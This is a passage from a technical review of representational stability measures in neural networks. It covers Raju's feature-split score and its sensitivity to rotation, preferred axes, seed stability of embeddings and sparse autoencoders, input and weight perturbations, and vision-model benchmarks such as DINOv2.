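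Suppose we write the same items in their two principal components. Dog becomes (2.83, 1.41), wolf (2.83, −1.41), oak (−2.83, 1.41) and pine (−2.83, −1.41). The points lie in a plane, so these two coordinates preserve every distance exactly. CKA with the original is 1, and the match with the animals-and-trees reference is still 0.87. But two coordinates can be split in half only one way, with the animal–tree component in one half and the other component in the other, so the score falls from 1/2 to −1/2.

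Rotations can move it in either direction:

| Axes | Dog's row | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | (2.83, 1.41) | −1/2 |
| Axes 1 and 3 rotated, as in Raju's counterexample | (−0.4, 1, 2.8, 1) | 1/6 |
| Original | (2, 1, 2, 1) | 1/2 |
| Axes 1 and 2 rotated by 45 degrees, and likewise 3 and 4 | (0.71, 2.12, 0.71, 2.12) | 1 |

All four rows of the table describe the same arrangement of points. Any method that uses only the distances between complete vectors will treat them as identical.

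### Changes that affect the score

Raju proves that multiplying the whole matrix by a number or reordering its columns does not change the score. The number cancels out of the cosine. Reordering only relabels the possible splits, so the average over all of them stays the same, although an estimate from 30 random splits may change slightly.

Rotation, by contrast, can change the score, as the four-item example shows. The October version also has a larger demonstration with 200 items and 64 coordinates, in which a rotation lowers the score from 0.903 to −0.008, although CKA between the original and rotated representations is 1.000.

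Shifting all the points together can also change the score, because cosine distance depends on where the origin is. Whitening, a common preprocessing step that equalises the variance in every direction, can change it as well. In one of the October version's tests on artificial data, whitening lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.50. Anyone who reports a feature-split score therefore has to say how they preprocessed the vectors.

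The effect of principal components is just as large in real models. Raju reduced each representation from 15 pretrained vision models on two sets of photographs to its first 64 principal components. The average score fell from 0.620 to −0.112, and all 30 combinations of model and dataset scored below zero. The proof in the October version establishes only that switching to principal components can change the score, not that the score must fall, so the drop is an empirical finding.

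Principal components are uncorrelated by construction, and each accounts for a different amount of variance, so two halves of them can reflect quite different distinctions among the items. Many analysts reduce embeddings to principal components before saving them, and a feature-split score computed from the saved vectors would mostly result from that reduction.

### Does the score behave as intended?

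In the first of several checks reported in the October version, Raju made artificial representations by mixing a signal shared across the coordinates with random noise in 21 different proportions. The rank correlation between the score and the signal setting was 0.997, so the score reliably ranks representations that differ only in how much shared signal they contain. But a rank correlation measures only whether the order is right, and nothing in the method suggests that a score of 0.6 means twice as much signal as 0.3.

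Across the 15 vision models and two datasets, scores from 400 images differed from scores from 1,600 images by 0.0115 on average. Sensitivity to the random seed was even lower, at 0.0047. In a larger test, Raju recomputed the scores of 170 vision models on one dataset, using three different seeds to choose the splits, and the model rankings agreed at 0.993 or better. Thirty splits and a few hundred images therefore seem to be enough, at least for image classifiers. These checks test only the precision of the estimate, so the score may still measure the wrong thing.

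In another test, Raju built a balanced set of artificial cases covering all four combinations of high or low score with high or low CKA. The rank correlation between the score and CKA was 0.204 in the October version, but the balanced design almost guaranteed a weak correlation. The test proves that each combination can exist, as the four-item example had already suggested, but it can't be used to estimate how often each occurs in trained models.

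### Redundancy across coordinates

The two halves of a split share no coordinates, so they can agree only if both contain the information needed to rank the pairs in the same order. A high score therefore requires the representation to encode the same relations more than once, which is why Raju describes the score as a diagnostic of redundancy.

The four-item matrix shows this, because its third column copies the first and its fourth copies the second. Without the copies, it is the principal-component version on a smaller scale, with a score of −1/2. Writing each column twice raises the score to 1/2. With more copies the score approaches 1, since nearly every random half then contains a similar mixture of both columns. Copying doesn't change the cosine distances between complete vectors or add information to the representation.

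Coordinates can be redundant without being copies of one another. If a hundred coordinates each respond to a different blend of size, shape and habitat, any fifty of them may give nearly the same distances between animals as the other fifty. A few very large coordinates can instead make the two halves disagree, because each falls in only one half, where it may dominate the distances, and the other half has nothing to match it.

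A representation with many effective dimensions need not have a high score. The participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the variance occupies, depends only on the variances of the principal components. It is therefore 1.47 for all four versions of the example, even though their scores range from −1/2 to 1.

Across 170 vision models, Raju found that scores tended to be lower in models with a higher participation ratio. The rank correlation averaged −0.36 over six datasets and ranged from −0.29 to −0.47. A plausible reason is that a simple geometry is easier to reproduce from a subset of coordinates. If items differ along just one direction and every coordinate carries a share of it, any half of the coordinates gives the same order. Such a representation would get a perfect score while distinguishing very little, so a high score is no evidence of a rich representation.

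The score also differs from the noise ceiling, although in the January version Raju presented it as an adaptation of noise-ceiling methods. A noise ceiling is computed by splitting the observations. Each half still uses every available neuron or coordinate, so disagreement between the halves reflects noise in the data. A trained network in normal use usually has no such noise, since the same photograph produces the same vector every time. Its feature-split score can still be low because different coordinates encode different distinctions.

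Treating the score as a ceiling gives wrong answers. For the four-item matrix, the earlier split-half calculation would turn the score of 1/2 into a ceiling of 0.82, but the match with the animals-and-trees reference is 0.87. In the October version, Raju says that the score doesn't limit how similar a representation can be to anything else.

### Why rotation is a problem

The main objection to the score is that rotating the vectors can change it without changing anything the model does. Suppose the next step in a network multiplies the vectors by a matrix of weights. If we rotate the vectors and apply the reverse rotation to the weights, the output stays the same. Two networks could therefore have scores of −1/2 and 1 while producing the same output for every input. On this view, the score mostly reflects which of many equivalent sets of axes training happened to produce.

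Raju accepts that "that concern is real" but replies that the score is for analyses in which the model's own coordinates matter, such as training a probe on a subset of units, pruning a network by deleting units, or using dropout, which switches off random units during training. Rotation affects all three because each acts on particular columns. Where only the distances between complete vectors matter, Raju says, sensitivity to rotation is no advantage. The October version also warns against reading the score as an intrinsic property of the underlying geometry, especially when comparing models whose coordinates mean different things.

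I find this reply only partly satisfying, even for pruning.

This reply works better for some of these uses than for others. The score compares one half of the coordinates with the other half, whereas someone who prunes a network wants to know how the remaining coordinates compare with the full set. In the principal-component version of the example, the score between the two halves is −1/2. Yet distances from the animal–tree component alone correlate at 0.87 with the full distances and match the reference perfectly, while distances from the other component correlate at 0 with the full distances. An engineer would need to know which half to keep, and an average over random splits doesn't show that.

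Shortened embeddings have a similar problem. EmbeddingGemma 2's training makes the first 128 coordinates usable as an embedding on their own, so the order of the coordinates matters, but the feature-split score ignores it.

### Do trained networks have preferred axes?

The objection depends on every set of axes being equally good. That is true if the next step is linear, but most networks also apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

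In the original axes of the example, ReLU leaves dog at (2, 1, 2, 1) and moves wolf to (2, 0, 2, 0), oak to (0, 1, 0, 1) and pine to (0, 0, 0, 0), so all four items remain distinct. In the version with a score of 1, every coordinate of oak and pine is negative, so ReLU moves both to zero and no later step can separate them. The two versions had identical distances between items before ReLU. Training might therefore favour some axes over others.

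Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, use a score that changes when a representation is rotated but not when its units are reordered, since unit 5 in one network need not correspond to unit 5 in another. For two networks of equal size, the score is the average correlation between paired units under the best one-to-one pairing. For networks of different sizes, a unit can be partially matched to several units.

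In one study, researchers trained convolutional image classifiers from different random starting weights, then gradually rotated the axes of one network while comparing it with another. The match was best in the original axes and declined steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. If the axes were arbitrary, rotation should have made no consistent difference. The same thing happened when they compared two architectures, ResNet20 and VGG16, and when they compared networks trained on different sets of photographs. The networks' axes were similar but by no means identical.

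This is compatible with Li and Ni's finding that individual coordinates of ResNet-18 hardly agreed across training runs. They compared coordinates with the same index, so reordering the coordinates would be enough to destroy that agreement, but it would not affect the feature-split score.

Some evidence suggests that brains also have preferred axes. Khosla and Williams compared four image-recognition networks with brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 pictures. Linear regression, which can recombine a network's units freely, gave similar rankings for three visual pathways. Matching individual units picked out the ventral pathway, which neuroscientists associate with object recognition, as the best fit. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, a conference abstract by Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), reports axes that were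 consistent between people, between networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. It also reports that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring. The abstract gives no figures for these findings, so the strength of the effects is hard to judge.

In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 small image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for avoiding them. At every layer, the networks that matched the reference classified images more accurately, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. This fits the idea that good axes help a network use its nonlinear functions. However, the matching score also depends on the overall geometry, so rewarding networks for avoiding the reference axes may have damaged the arrangement of points as well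 as the axes. The conference abstract doesn't compare either group with networks trained normally.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), which introduced the technique of the same name, describes activation functions whose special directions differ from the coordinate axes. After training, the activity of networks with these functions clustered around the special directions rather than the axes. This is good evidence that the activation function creates the preference. A network's preferred directions therefore need not be its coordinates, and when they are not, splitting the coordinates would miss them.

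Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, offer a mathematical explanation. ReLU has a kink at zero, where its output stops being flat and begins to rise. Suppose a linear map can translate one network's layer into another's both before and after the ReLU step. A linear map can't create or remove a kink, so the kinks in the two networks must occur for the same inputs. Every unit whose kink the task uses then has a partner in the other network that differs only in scale. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of such units that a layer needs to solve it. For a layer with d units, they prove that

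share of matched axes ≥ m/d

If a task needs at least 384 of a layer's 512 units, at least 75% of the axes must match. Another theorem extends the argument from a network's final layer back to its earlier ones. It assumes that the networks have no redundant units and that training avoids certain rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi leave to future work whether real networks and brains meet these conditions.

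Even if they do, the theory answers only part of the objection to the feature-split score. Yamins and Nayebi point out that two networks can have the same preferred axes but different numbers of copies of each. The copies don't affect the task, but they can change the distances that RSA compares. They can also change the feature-split score, as the duplicated columns in the four-item matrix did. A hard task may therefore determine which axes a network has without determining how many copies of each it has.

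Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are built from blocks that each add their results to a running total called the residual stream. Within each block, attention mixes information between words or image patches, and the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each of many hidden units separately. Yamins and Nayebi find that their argument implies preferred axes for the MLP's hidden units and preferred components for attention, but neither for the residual stream. Training could still favour some residual coordinates in a particular model, but the theory gives no reason to expect this.

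### When the objection wins

The objection is decisive when every downstream task uses complete vectors and ignores their axes. A search engine that ranks documents by cosine similarity returns the same results whether the feature-split score is −1/2 or 1. A linear probe trained on all the coordinates, with a penalty on the overall size of its weights, also makes the same predictions in both cases, so a low score is no reason to reject a model for either use.

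After whitening or a switch to principal components, the score describes vectors in axes that the analyst chose, not axes from the model. The axes of a transformer's residual stream do come from the model, but even there, a difference in score between two models is not enough evidence that they learned different things.

Raju trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 15 seeds and, in the October version, reports an average score of 0.805 with a standard deviation of 0.003. The score is therefore reproducible with this training recipe, but the scores might have been just as consistent if each run had ended with randomly rotated axes. A random rotation of several hundred coordinates tends to spread every direction across all of them, so different random rotations usually give nearly the same score.

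A better control is to rotate a model's vectors at random many times and compute the score for each rotated version. If the original score lies within the range of scores from the rotated versions, the model's original axes have no detectable effect on it. If the original score is clearly lower, the model concentrates particular distinctions in particular coordinates. The average score over the rotations is also useful for comparing models, because it doesn't depend on the original axes.

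The objection is weakest for recordings from the brain, because neurons are physical cells and an electrode picks up only some of them. A rotated mixture of neurons has to be computed after the recording. If two random halves of the recorded cells give different geometries, another sample of cells might well have led to a different conclusion about how the brain area organises the same pictures.

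## Measuring stability across inputs, samples and training runs

The feature-split score measures stability when half the coordinates are lost, but engineers also retrain models, feed them blurred photographs, test them on new items and compress their weights. For most of these changes, stability can be measured by correlating dissimilarity matrices built before and after the change.

stability under g = average over draws of g of rank correlation( D(X), D(g(X)) )

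As before, D is the upper half of a dissimilarity matrix, and g(X) is the representation matrix X after the perturbation g. If g is random, as with a new training seed, we repeat the comparison and average the results.

A high score under one perturbation doesn't imply a high score under another. Repeating a measurement on the ResNet-18 classifiers that Li and Ni trained gives the same result, but retraining them scrambles the individual coordinates.

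### Training again from another seed

Li and Ni compared three training runs on CIFAR-100, using the 512 numbers that each network computes just before its output layer. For two runs a and b, they calculated

r = (1/512) Σⱼ correlation across images of coordinate j in run a with coordinate j in run b

They also compared the runs in ways that don't depend on the axes and repeated most of the work on CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs with ten classes.

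| Agreement between runs | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate by coordinate | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Coordinate by coordinate, after alignment | 0.813 | 0.902 |
| Distances between pairs of images | 0.823 | not computed |
| Linear CKA | 0.852 | 0.924 |

The value of 0.813 is a reliability, so about 81% of the variation among images along a typical aligned coordinate would reappear in another run. Averaging K aligned runs would raise the reliability to Kr/(1 + (K − 1)r), where r is the reliability of a single run, or 0.93 for three runs. The CKA value of 0.852 can't be read as a percentage of anything the runs share.

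Li and Ni measured agreement on images they hadn't used for the alignment. This matters because a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable angles and can fit a lot of noise. If we had only 50 images and replaced both runs with random numbers, the 50 rows of each table would have similar lengths and, in so many dimensions, be nearly at right angles to one another. A rotation could then carry one table almost exactly onto the other, with a cosine above 0.95, but the agreement would vanish on new images. In Li and Ni's data, the held-out value stayed between 0.807 and 0.817 when they fitted the rotation on 25% to 75% of the test images, so overfitting can't explain the agreement.

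Agreement between seeds shows what a training recipe reliably produces, including its mistakes. If every photograph of a wolf in the training set has snow in it, networks trained from different seeds may all place images of wolves near images of ski slopes, and retraining on the same photographs with new seeds will not reveal the problem.

Researchers had earlier observed seed instability in word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. *Understanding the Stability of Medical Concept Embeddings* (2019) summarises studies in which retraining on the same text with the same settings changed which words were closest to a given word. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea, 2018) investigates the causes. According to *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019), it measures a word's stability as the overlap between the word's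 10 nearest neighbours in two embedding spaces. In word2vec embeddings trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, words of medium frequency varied hugely in stability, so frequency alone couldn't explain it. The measure can exaggerate instability, because a tiny change in distance can swap a word's tenth and eleventh neighbours when they are almost equally close.

Suppose a historian trains embeddings on newspapers from 1900 and from 1950 and finds that the neighbours of "broadcast" have changed from farming words to radio words. Before calling this a change in meaning, the historian needs to know how much the neighbours change between two training runs on the same newspapers. *Word Embeddings* (2020) examined this variation word by word. For each of three embedding methods, it compared 16 runs on the Hindi Wikipedia and 16 on the Polish Wikipedia, giving 120 pairs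 of runs per method and language.

Someone who builds a product on embeddings may care more about the product's output than about the embeddings themselves. *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings* (2020) therefore trains a separate model on each of two embeddings and measures the percentage of predictions that differ. These differences may not show up in accuracy, since two spam filters that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of messages. Users will notice if a message that was accepted yesterday goes to the spam folder today.

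### Features in sparse autoencoders

The same question now arises for the features that sparse autoencoders find in language models, since researchers try to describe what each feature responds to. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features were shared across runs with different seeds.

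Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for individual features. They trained 96 autoencoders on the activity of one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. Every run received the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They took one run as the anchor and calculated, for each of its features,

p = (number of other runs with a feature at cosine 0.7 or higher) / 95

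The average was about 0.75. Around 52% of features reappeared in at least 91 of the 95 other runs, and around 10% in four or fewer. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, because the language model and the number of features were different. They also depend on the threshold, a cosine of 0.7, which allows an angle of about 46 degrees between "the same" feature in two runs. With a stricter threshold, fewer features would count as stable.

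To test whether the features that fail to reappear are just noise, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted features and measured how well the autoencoder still reconstructed GPT-2's activity and how well GPT-2 predicted the next word from the reconstruction. Unstable features are active less often, so the team deleted four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. Deleting the stable features still did much more damage.

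The unstable features occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions they spanned in one run also accounted well for the unstable features in other runs. As with Li and Ni's networks, comparing individual axes missed structure that the runs shared. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial dataset with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane within a 32-dimensional space. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. This experiment doesn't prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 has the same cause.

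A control with an untrained GPT-2 is perhaps the best argument for checking stability across seeds. When the team trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Automatic descriptions of the features from this random network could still score highly for accuracy, so a researcher relying on the descriptions alone might have believed that it contained meaningful concepts.

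Stability alone is a poor basis for choosing an autoencoder, because a more stable one can explain less of the model's activity. In an older type with a penalty on total activity, only 0.3% of features were unstable, compared with 9.8% in the main type, which keeps only the 64 strongest features at a time. But the older type explained 83.3% of the variance in GPT-2's activity, compared with 89.2% for the main type. Gerasimov and colleagues addressed this by starting a new autoencoder from the most stable features of several runs. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as the standard version.

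These results also cast doubt on the PaliGemma 2 check described earlier, in which retrained autoencoders kept nearly every feature in the same numbered position. The training objective doesn't favour any ordering of the features, so independent random starts should have produced different orderings. The runs probably shared a starting point, which would make the test much easier to pass.

### Changing the input

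For input stability, we alter every item in the same way, for instance by blurring each photograph, and compare the two representations. Procrustes distortion is the mismatch that remains after the best rotation, reflection and change of scale:

distortion = min over Q and s of ‖X − sX′Q‖² / ‖X‖² = 1 − c²

X and X′ hold the original and altered items, with the mean of each column subtracted. Q and the best cosine, c, are as in the earlier Procrustes formula, and s is a scale factor. A distortion of 0 means the arrangement kept its shape.

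*Geometric Stability of Representation Manifolds as a Training-Free Diagnostic*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, applies Procrustes analysis to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image. Developers usually choose the alterations by training a model with each set and comparing the results, which takes a lot of compute. The paper instead passes altered images through an existing, strong encoder and measures how much each alteration distorts the geometry of their representations. It reports a statistically significant relationship between preserving the geometry and preserving the meaning of the images. This doesn't show that the method could replace training runs, because a significant relationship can still be too weak to rank two similar augmentations.

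The paper also examines cases in which geometric closeness doesn't coincide with the ability to tell individual images apart. In the four-item example, suppose blurring subtracts 4 from coordinates 1 and 3 of every item. The straight-line distances among the blurred items stay the same as before, and the Procrustes distortion is 0. But dog moves from (2, 1, 2, 1) to (−2, 1, −2, 1), where the sharp image of oak was, and blurred wolf lands on pine. Searching a catalogue of sharp photographs with a blurred photograph of either animal will return a tree. To detect this, we have to look up each altered item among the originals and count how often its own original is nearest.

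For very small changes, we can use calculus. Let f(x) be the vector that the model produces for an input x. The Jacobian J is the matrix whose entry Jᵢⱼ gives the change in output i per small change in input j, so for a small change δ

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

If we add independent noise with variance σ² to every input number, the average squared movement of the representation is about σ² ΣJᵢⱼ². An input change of length ε can move the representation by at most about ε times the largest singular value of J, which is the largest factor by which J stretches any direction.

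Worst-case sensitivity can be much higher than average sensitivity. A CIFAR photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose J stretches one direction among them by a factor of 10 and maps all the others to zero. Random noise of length ε then typically moves the representation by about 0.18ε, because only a small part of the noise lies along the sensitive direction. An attacker who chose a perturbation of the same length along that direction could move it by 10ε, about 55 times as far. A model could therefore score well on a test with random noise and still be easy to attack.

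A low Jacobian can also mean that the model hardly distinguishes its inputs. For example, a model that gives every photograph the same vector has a Jacobian of zero but is useless. Doubling all the output numbers doubles J without changing any cosine distance, so it makes sense to divide sensitivity by the typical distance between items.

The full Jacobian from 3,072 inputs to 512 outputs has over 1.5 million entries for each photograph. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* instead studies the vectors that represent a few chosen changes at each data point, such as a tiny augmentation or a little noise. We can estimate each vector by running the model on the photograph and on a slightly altered copy, then dividing the difference between the outputs by the size of the change.

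*Gauge-invariant representation holonomy* measures how a representation changes around a closed loop of inputs. At each step, it finds the rotation that best matches the local arrangement of points with the next one. If these rotations don't cancel out over the full loop, the representation has a kind of curvature that comparing fixed points can miss. The measure separated models that looked similar under CKA, and it correlated with robustness to corrupted images and to adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors.

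### Choosing other items

The bootstrap estimates how much a score depends on which items happen to be in the sample. We draw n items at random from the original n, allowing repeats, recompute the score and do this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval for the score.

Repeated items add artificial agreement between the dissimilarity matrices, because a duplicate is at distance 0 from its copy in both the representation and the reference. With 17 items, about one pair in 17 will be an item and its copy, and we should leave those pairs out. A draw contains only about 11 different items on average, so the intervals will often be wide.

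We should resample the items we want to generalise over. In the Reddit study, that would have meant resampling communities as well as posts.

Even then, the bootstrap only resamples items that were collected. Resampling a thousand photographs of pets can't show us how the model arranges fish. A small set can also look misleadingly stable. In the four-item example, the match with the animals-and-trees reference stays at 0.87 whichever item we remove, but a third of the relabellings in the permutation test scored just as well.

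### Repeating a measurement

Neurons respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture. To find out how far this affects the geometry, researchers use the same split-half correlation as for a noise ceiling:

trial reliability = rank correlation( D(M₁), D(M₂) )

M₁ and M₂ hold the average responses to each picture in the two halves of the trials. Raju calls both this score and the feature-split score Shesha, so the name doesn't identify the perturbation. *Geometric Phase Transition Enables Extreme Hippocampal Memory Capacity* (2026) calls them sample-split and feature-split stability.

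In *Geometric Stability of Neural Population Codes* (first preprint version, June 2026), Raju applied the trial version to published recordings from mice that were comparing the contrast of two images. Raju contrasted the reliability of the distances with the stability of the centroid, the average pattern of activity over all trials. The centroid's stability was measured as the cosine between the centroids of the first and second halves of a session.

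| Brain region | Trial reliability of distances | Centroid similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Striatum | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Hippocampus | 0.19 | 0.94 |

The centroid of a set of items, their average position, can stay the same while the distances between them change, and vice versa. If wolf and oak trade places in the four-item example, the centroid stays the same, but dog is now closest to oak. If all four items move the same distance in the same direction, the centroid moves, but the straight-line distances between the items stay the same.

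It is much less certain that the striatum and hippocampus differ in this way. Trial reliability tends to rise with the number of neurons and repetitions, so a region can look more stable only because the electrode reached more cells. The current version, retitled *Geometric Reliability of Neural Population Codes* (Raju, 2026), uses ten neurons and two repetitions per condition in each half for every recording. The average reliability over 312 recordings from ten mice was only 0.0402. Visual areas averaged 0.076 and hippocampal areas 0.019, but the differences among regions weren't significant after correction for multiple tests.

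The link with behaviour disappeared too. In the first version, activity in regions with more reliable distances followed the animals' correct and incorrect choices more closely, with a correlation of 0.18. In the new analysis, Raju measured reliability on one set of trials and the relation between activity and the direction of the animals' choices on another, so that shared noise couldn't create an association, and the coefficient was −0.01.

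Raju also simulated the reliability to expect if the order of the trials didn't matter. The simulation kept the average response to each condition and added deviations drawn at random from actual trials. The expected reliability was 0.1095, well above the observed 0.0402. Changes in the brain during a session could explain the gap, but so could bias in the simulation. The measured averages contain noise, which makes the conditions look more different than they are, so a simulation based on those averages will tend to overestimate reliability even if nothing changes over time.

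Raju tested the effect of time directly, which gives better evidence. For each condition, Raju took the two earliest and two latest trials. A blocked split compares the early trials with the late ones, while an interleaved split puts one early and one late trial in each half. Both splits use the same neurons and trials, but reliability was 0.027 higher for interleaved splits, a large difference next to an average of 0.040. In a second test, Raju divided sessions into four successive blocks and found that the geometry was less similar between blocks that were further apart. The p-value was 1/1,024, the lowest possible in this test with ten mice, so similarity fell with time in all ten.

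How we divide the trials determines which kind of stability we measure. Comparing odd with even trials, as Raju did in the first version, mixes early and late trials in both halves. This works for estimating noise but hides slow changes. Testing whether the geometry at the start of a session still holds at the end requires a blocked split.

### Changing the weights

To test how much a representation depends on the exact values of a model's weights, we can add random noise to them, run the same items through the altered model and compare the distances:

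W′ = W + σsE

W is a layer's weight matrix, s is the standard deviation of its entries, E contains independent random numbers with variance 1, and σ sets the noise strength. Scaling the noise by s matters because many networks can compute the same function with very different weights. In a ReLU network without bias terms, we can multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing the output. Noise of a fixed size would then be ten times weaker relative to the first layer's weights and ten times stronger relative to the second's.

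Random changes to the weights, like random noise in the input, rarely point in the most damaging direction. Further training moves many weights in a coordinated way, so a model that tolerates noise may still change considerably after a short fine-tuning run.

Quantizing a weight to b bits leaves it 2ᵇ possible values, and if they are evenly spaced the step between them is

step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2ᵇ − 1)

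Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, but a single extreme weight can make the step much larger. For weights between −1 and 1, four bits give a step of 0.13. If one weight equals 10, the step grows to 0.73, and all the others are rounded to four of the 16 available values.

Quantizing a word-embedding model's weights changes the representation directly, because the weights include the word vectors. *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings* treats the number of coordinates and the number of bits per coordinate as separate influences on how many predictions change. A vector with 100 eight-bit coordinates takes as much memory as one with 200 four-bit coordinates, but the two may differ in stability.

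Suppose we store the four-item matrix with one bit per coordinate, keeping only the signs. Dog becomes (1, 1, 1, 1), wolf (1, −1, 1, −1), oak (−1, 1, −1, 1) and pine (−1, −1, −1, −1). The six distances change from 0.4, 1.6, 2, 2, 1.6 and 0.4 to 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1. Stability, measured by rank correlation with the original distances, is high (0.87) because the most distant pairs are still the most distant. But dog is now as close to oak as to wolf, so the match with the animals-and-trees reference has fallen from 0.87 to 0.50.

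## What coordinate stability predicts in vision models

The feature-split score measures how closely the distances between inputs agree when computed from two random halves of a representation's coordinates. It needs no labels and little computing time, so it would be a convenient tool if it predicted how a model behaves in use. Most of the evidence on this comes from image models. In the October 2026 version of the preprint, Raju computed the score for 170 pretrained vision models and compared it with several measures of usefulness.

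### Stability and transfer

The models come from timm, a public library, and fall into 36 families, including CLIP, whose models learn to match photographs with captions. Raju ran every model on six labelled datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (everyday objects and animals), Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds), Flowers-102 (flower species), DTD (textures) and EuroSAT (satellite images of land). The vectors came from the layer just before each model's output.

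LogME estimates how well a linear model could predict the labels from these vectors, without training one. For a single class, let y hold 1 for each image in the class and 0 for each of the others, and suppose that y = Xw + noise. LogME doesn't search for the best weights w. It averages over all possible weights, treating small ones as more likely. If the weights have variance a and the noise has variance b, the labels have probability

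p(y | X) = Normal(y; mean 0, covariance a·XXᵀ + b·I)

LogME is the logarithm of this probability, maximized over a and b, divided by the number of images and averaged over the classes. A higher value means the representation suits the task better. Labels are the coarsest kind of reference structure, so comparing LogME with the feature-split score also tests whether representations that match a reference better tend to be more stable.

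LogME depends on the representation only through XXᵀ, the table of dot products, which rotation doesn't change. For any given labels, the four versions of the four-item example therefore have the same LogME, although their feature-split scores range from −1/2 to 1. A representation that transfers well can have a high or low feature-split score, and a correlation between the two across real models would only show which combinations training tends to produce.

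Across model families other than DINOv2, the rank correlation between transfer and stability was +0.21, which isn't statistically significant. With about 35 families, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.5. A moderate positive relation is still possible, but a strong trade-off is very unlikely.

The relation between transfer and stability also varies across datasets. For each dataset, Raju ranked the families by transfer and by stability, then took the median slope over all pairs of families. The slope was +0.47 on EuroSAT, +0.34 on DTD, +0.33 on CIFAR-10, +0.16 on CIFAR-100, −0.03 on Oxford Pets and −0.39 on Flowers-102. A slope of +0.33 means a family three places higher for transfer is typically about one place higher for stability.

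### The trade-off claimed in January

In the January version, Raju tested 94 models in 19 families and concluded that training for transfer reduces stability, and that the loss grows with the number of classes and the fineness of the distinctions. Raju called this loss a "geometric tax". The correlation between LogME and the stability score was −0.002 on CIFAR-10, −0.17 on CIFAR-100 and −0.44 on Oxford Pets, but EuroSAT was an exception at +0.45. Raju recommended models with high LogME for transfer learning and models with high stability scores for safety-critical uses.

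The October version keeps the phrase "geometric tax" only to describe individual cases and says that the benchmark doesn't imply a general trade-off. We can calculate the like-for-like figures across all 170 models from its published correlations, which come from a test described below. They are about +0.20 on CIFAR-10, +0.06 on CIFAR-100, −0.21 on Oxford Pets and +0.58 on EuroSAT. All four are higher than in January, and the first two have changed from negative to positive.

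Part of the January claim may still hold. On Oxford Pets and Flowers-102 (about −0.39), where the classes are breeds and species, individual models that transfer better tend to be less stable. But two datasets are too few to show that the fine distinctions between classes are the reason.

The claim that multi-scale models are more stable held up less well. In January, models that process an image at several scales, such as Swin, were more stable than single-scale models, such as the standard vision transformer, on five of the six datasets. In October, the multi-scale models had a significant advantage only on Flowers-102, where they averaged 0.86 against 0.75. On Oxford Pets, the single-scale models scored higher, at 0.74 against 0.67. The preprint gives p = 1.000 for the Oxford Pets comparison and describes its tests as two-sided. With these averages and spreads, a two-sided test should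 have found a clear difference in favour of the single-scale models. A one-sided test for a multi-scale advantage would give 1.000, because the difference is in the opposite direction.

The claim about training objectives was better supported. The 29 models trained on images with text scored higher on all six datasets than the 41 trained on images alone, without labels. On CIFAR-10 the averages were 0.80 and 0.67. The two groups also differ in architecture and training data, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference explains the higher scores.

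### DINOv2 and DINOv3

DINOv2, a family of models from Meta, learns from unlabelled images by training one network to reproduce the outputs of another. It was the main example in January and remains the clearest case of good transfer with low stability. The table gives the results for its largest model and their ranks among the 170 models.

| Dataset | Transfer rank (LogME) | Feature-split score | Stability rank |
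|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 0.414 | 160 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 0.319 | 158 |
| Flowers-102 | 3 | 0.152 | 168 |
| DTD | 30 | 0.502 | 129 |
| Oxford Pets | 30 | 0.569 | 141 |
| EuroSAT | 16 | 0.987 | 4 |

The model is in the bottom quartile for stability on five datasets and near the top on EuroSAT. Its weights and axes are the same for every dataset, so its rank changes from 168th to fourth only because the images differ. A feature-split score therefore describes a model on a particular set of images, and a ranking from one set may not hold for another. Most models score high on EuroSAT, perhaps because satellite images of forests, lakes and fields differ in a few broad ways that any half of the coordinates can capture.

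DINOv2's variance was also spread over more effective dimensions than that of any other family in the benchmark, which fits the negative correlation between participation ratio and score described earlier. When images differ in many directions, most pairs are nearly the same distance apart, so removing half the coordinates changes how the distances rank. In one of Raju's artificial tests, 200 random points with 256 independent coordinates had a score of −0.001. DINOv2's low score may therefore come from this spread of variance. If so, the score would stay low in the random-rotation control.

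DINOv3, the next generation, scored substantially higher for stability and still transferred well. Its training includes Gram anchoring, which keeps the dot products between patches of an image close to those from an earlier stage of training. The two generations also differ in several other ways, and Raju says that only a controlled experiment on a fixed architecture could identify the cause of the improvement. Dot products don't change under rotation, so Gram anchoring can't by itself favour one set of axes over another. If it raised the score, it probably did so by changing the arrangement of the points.

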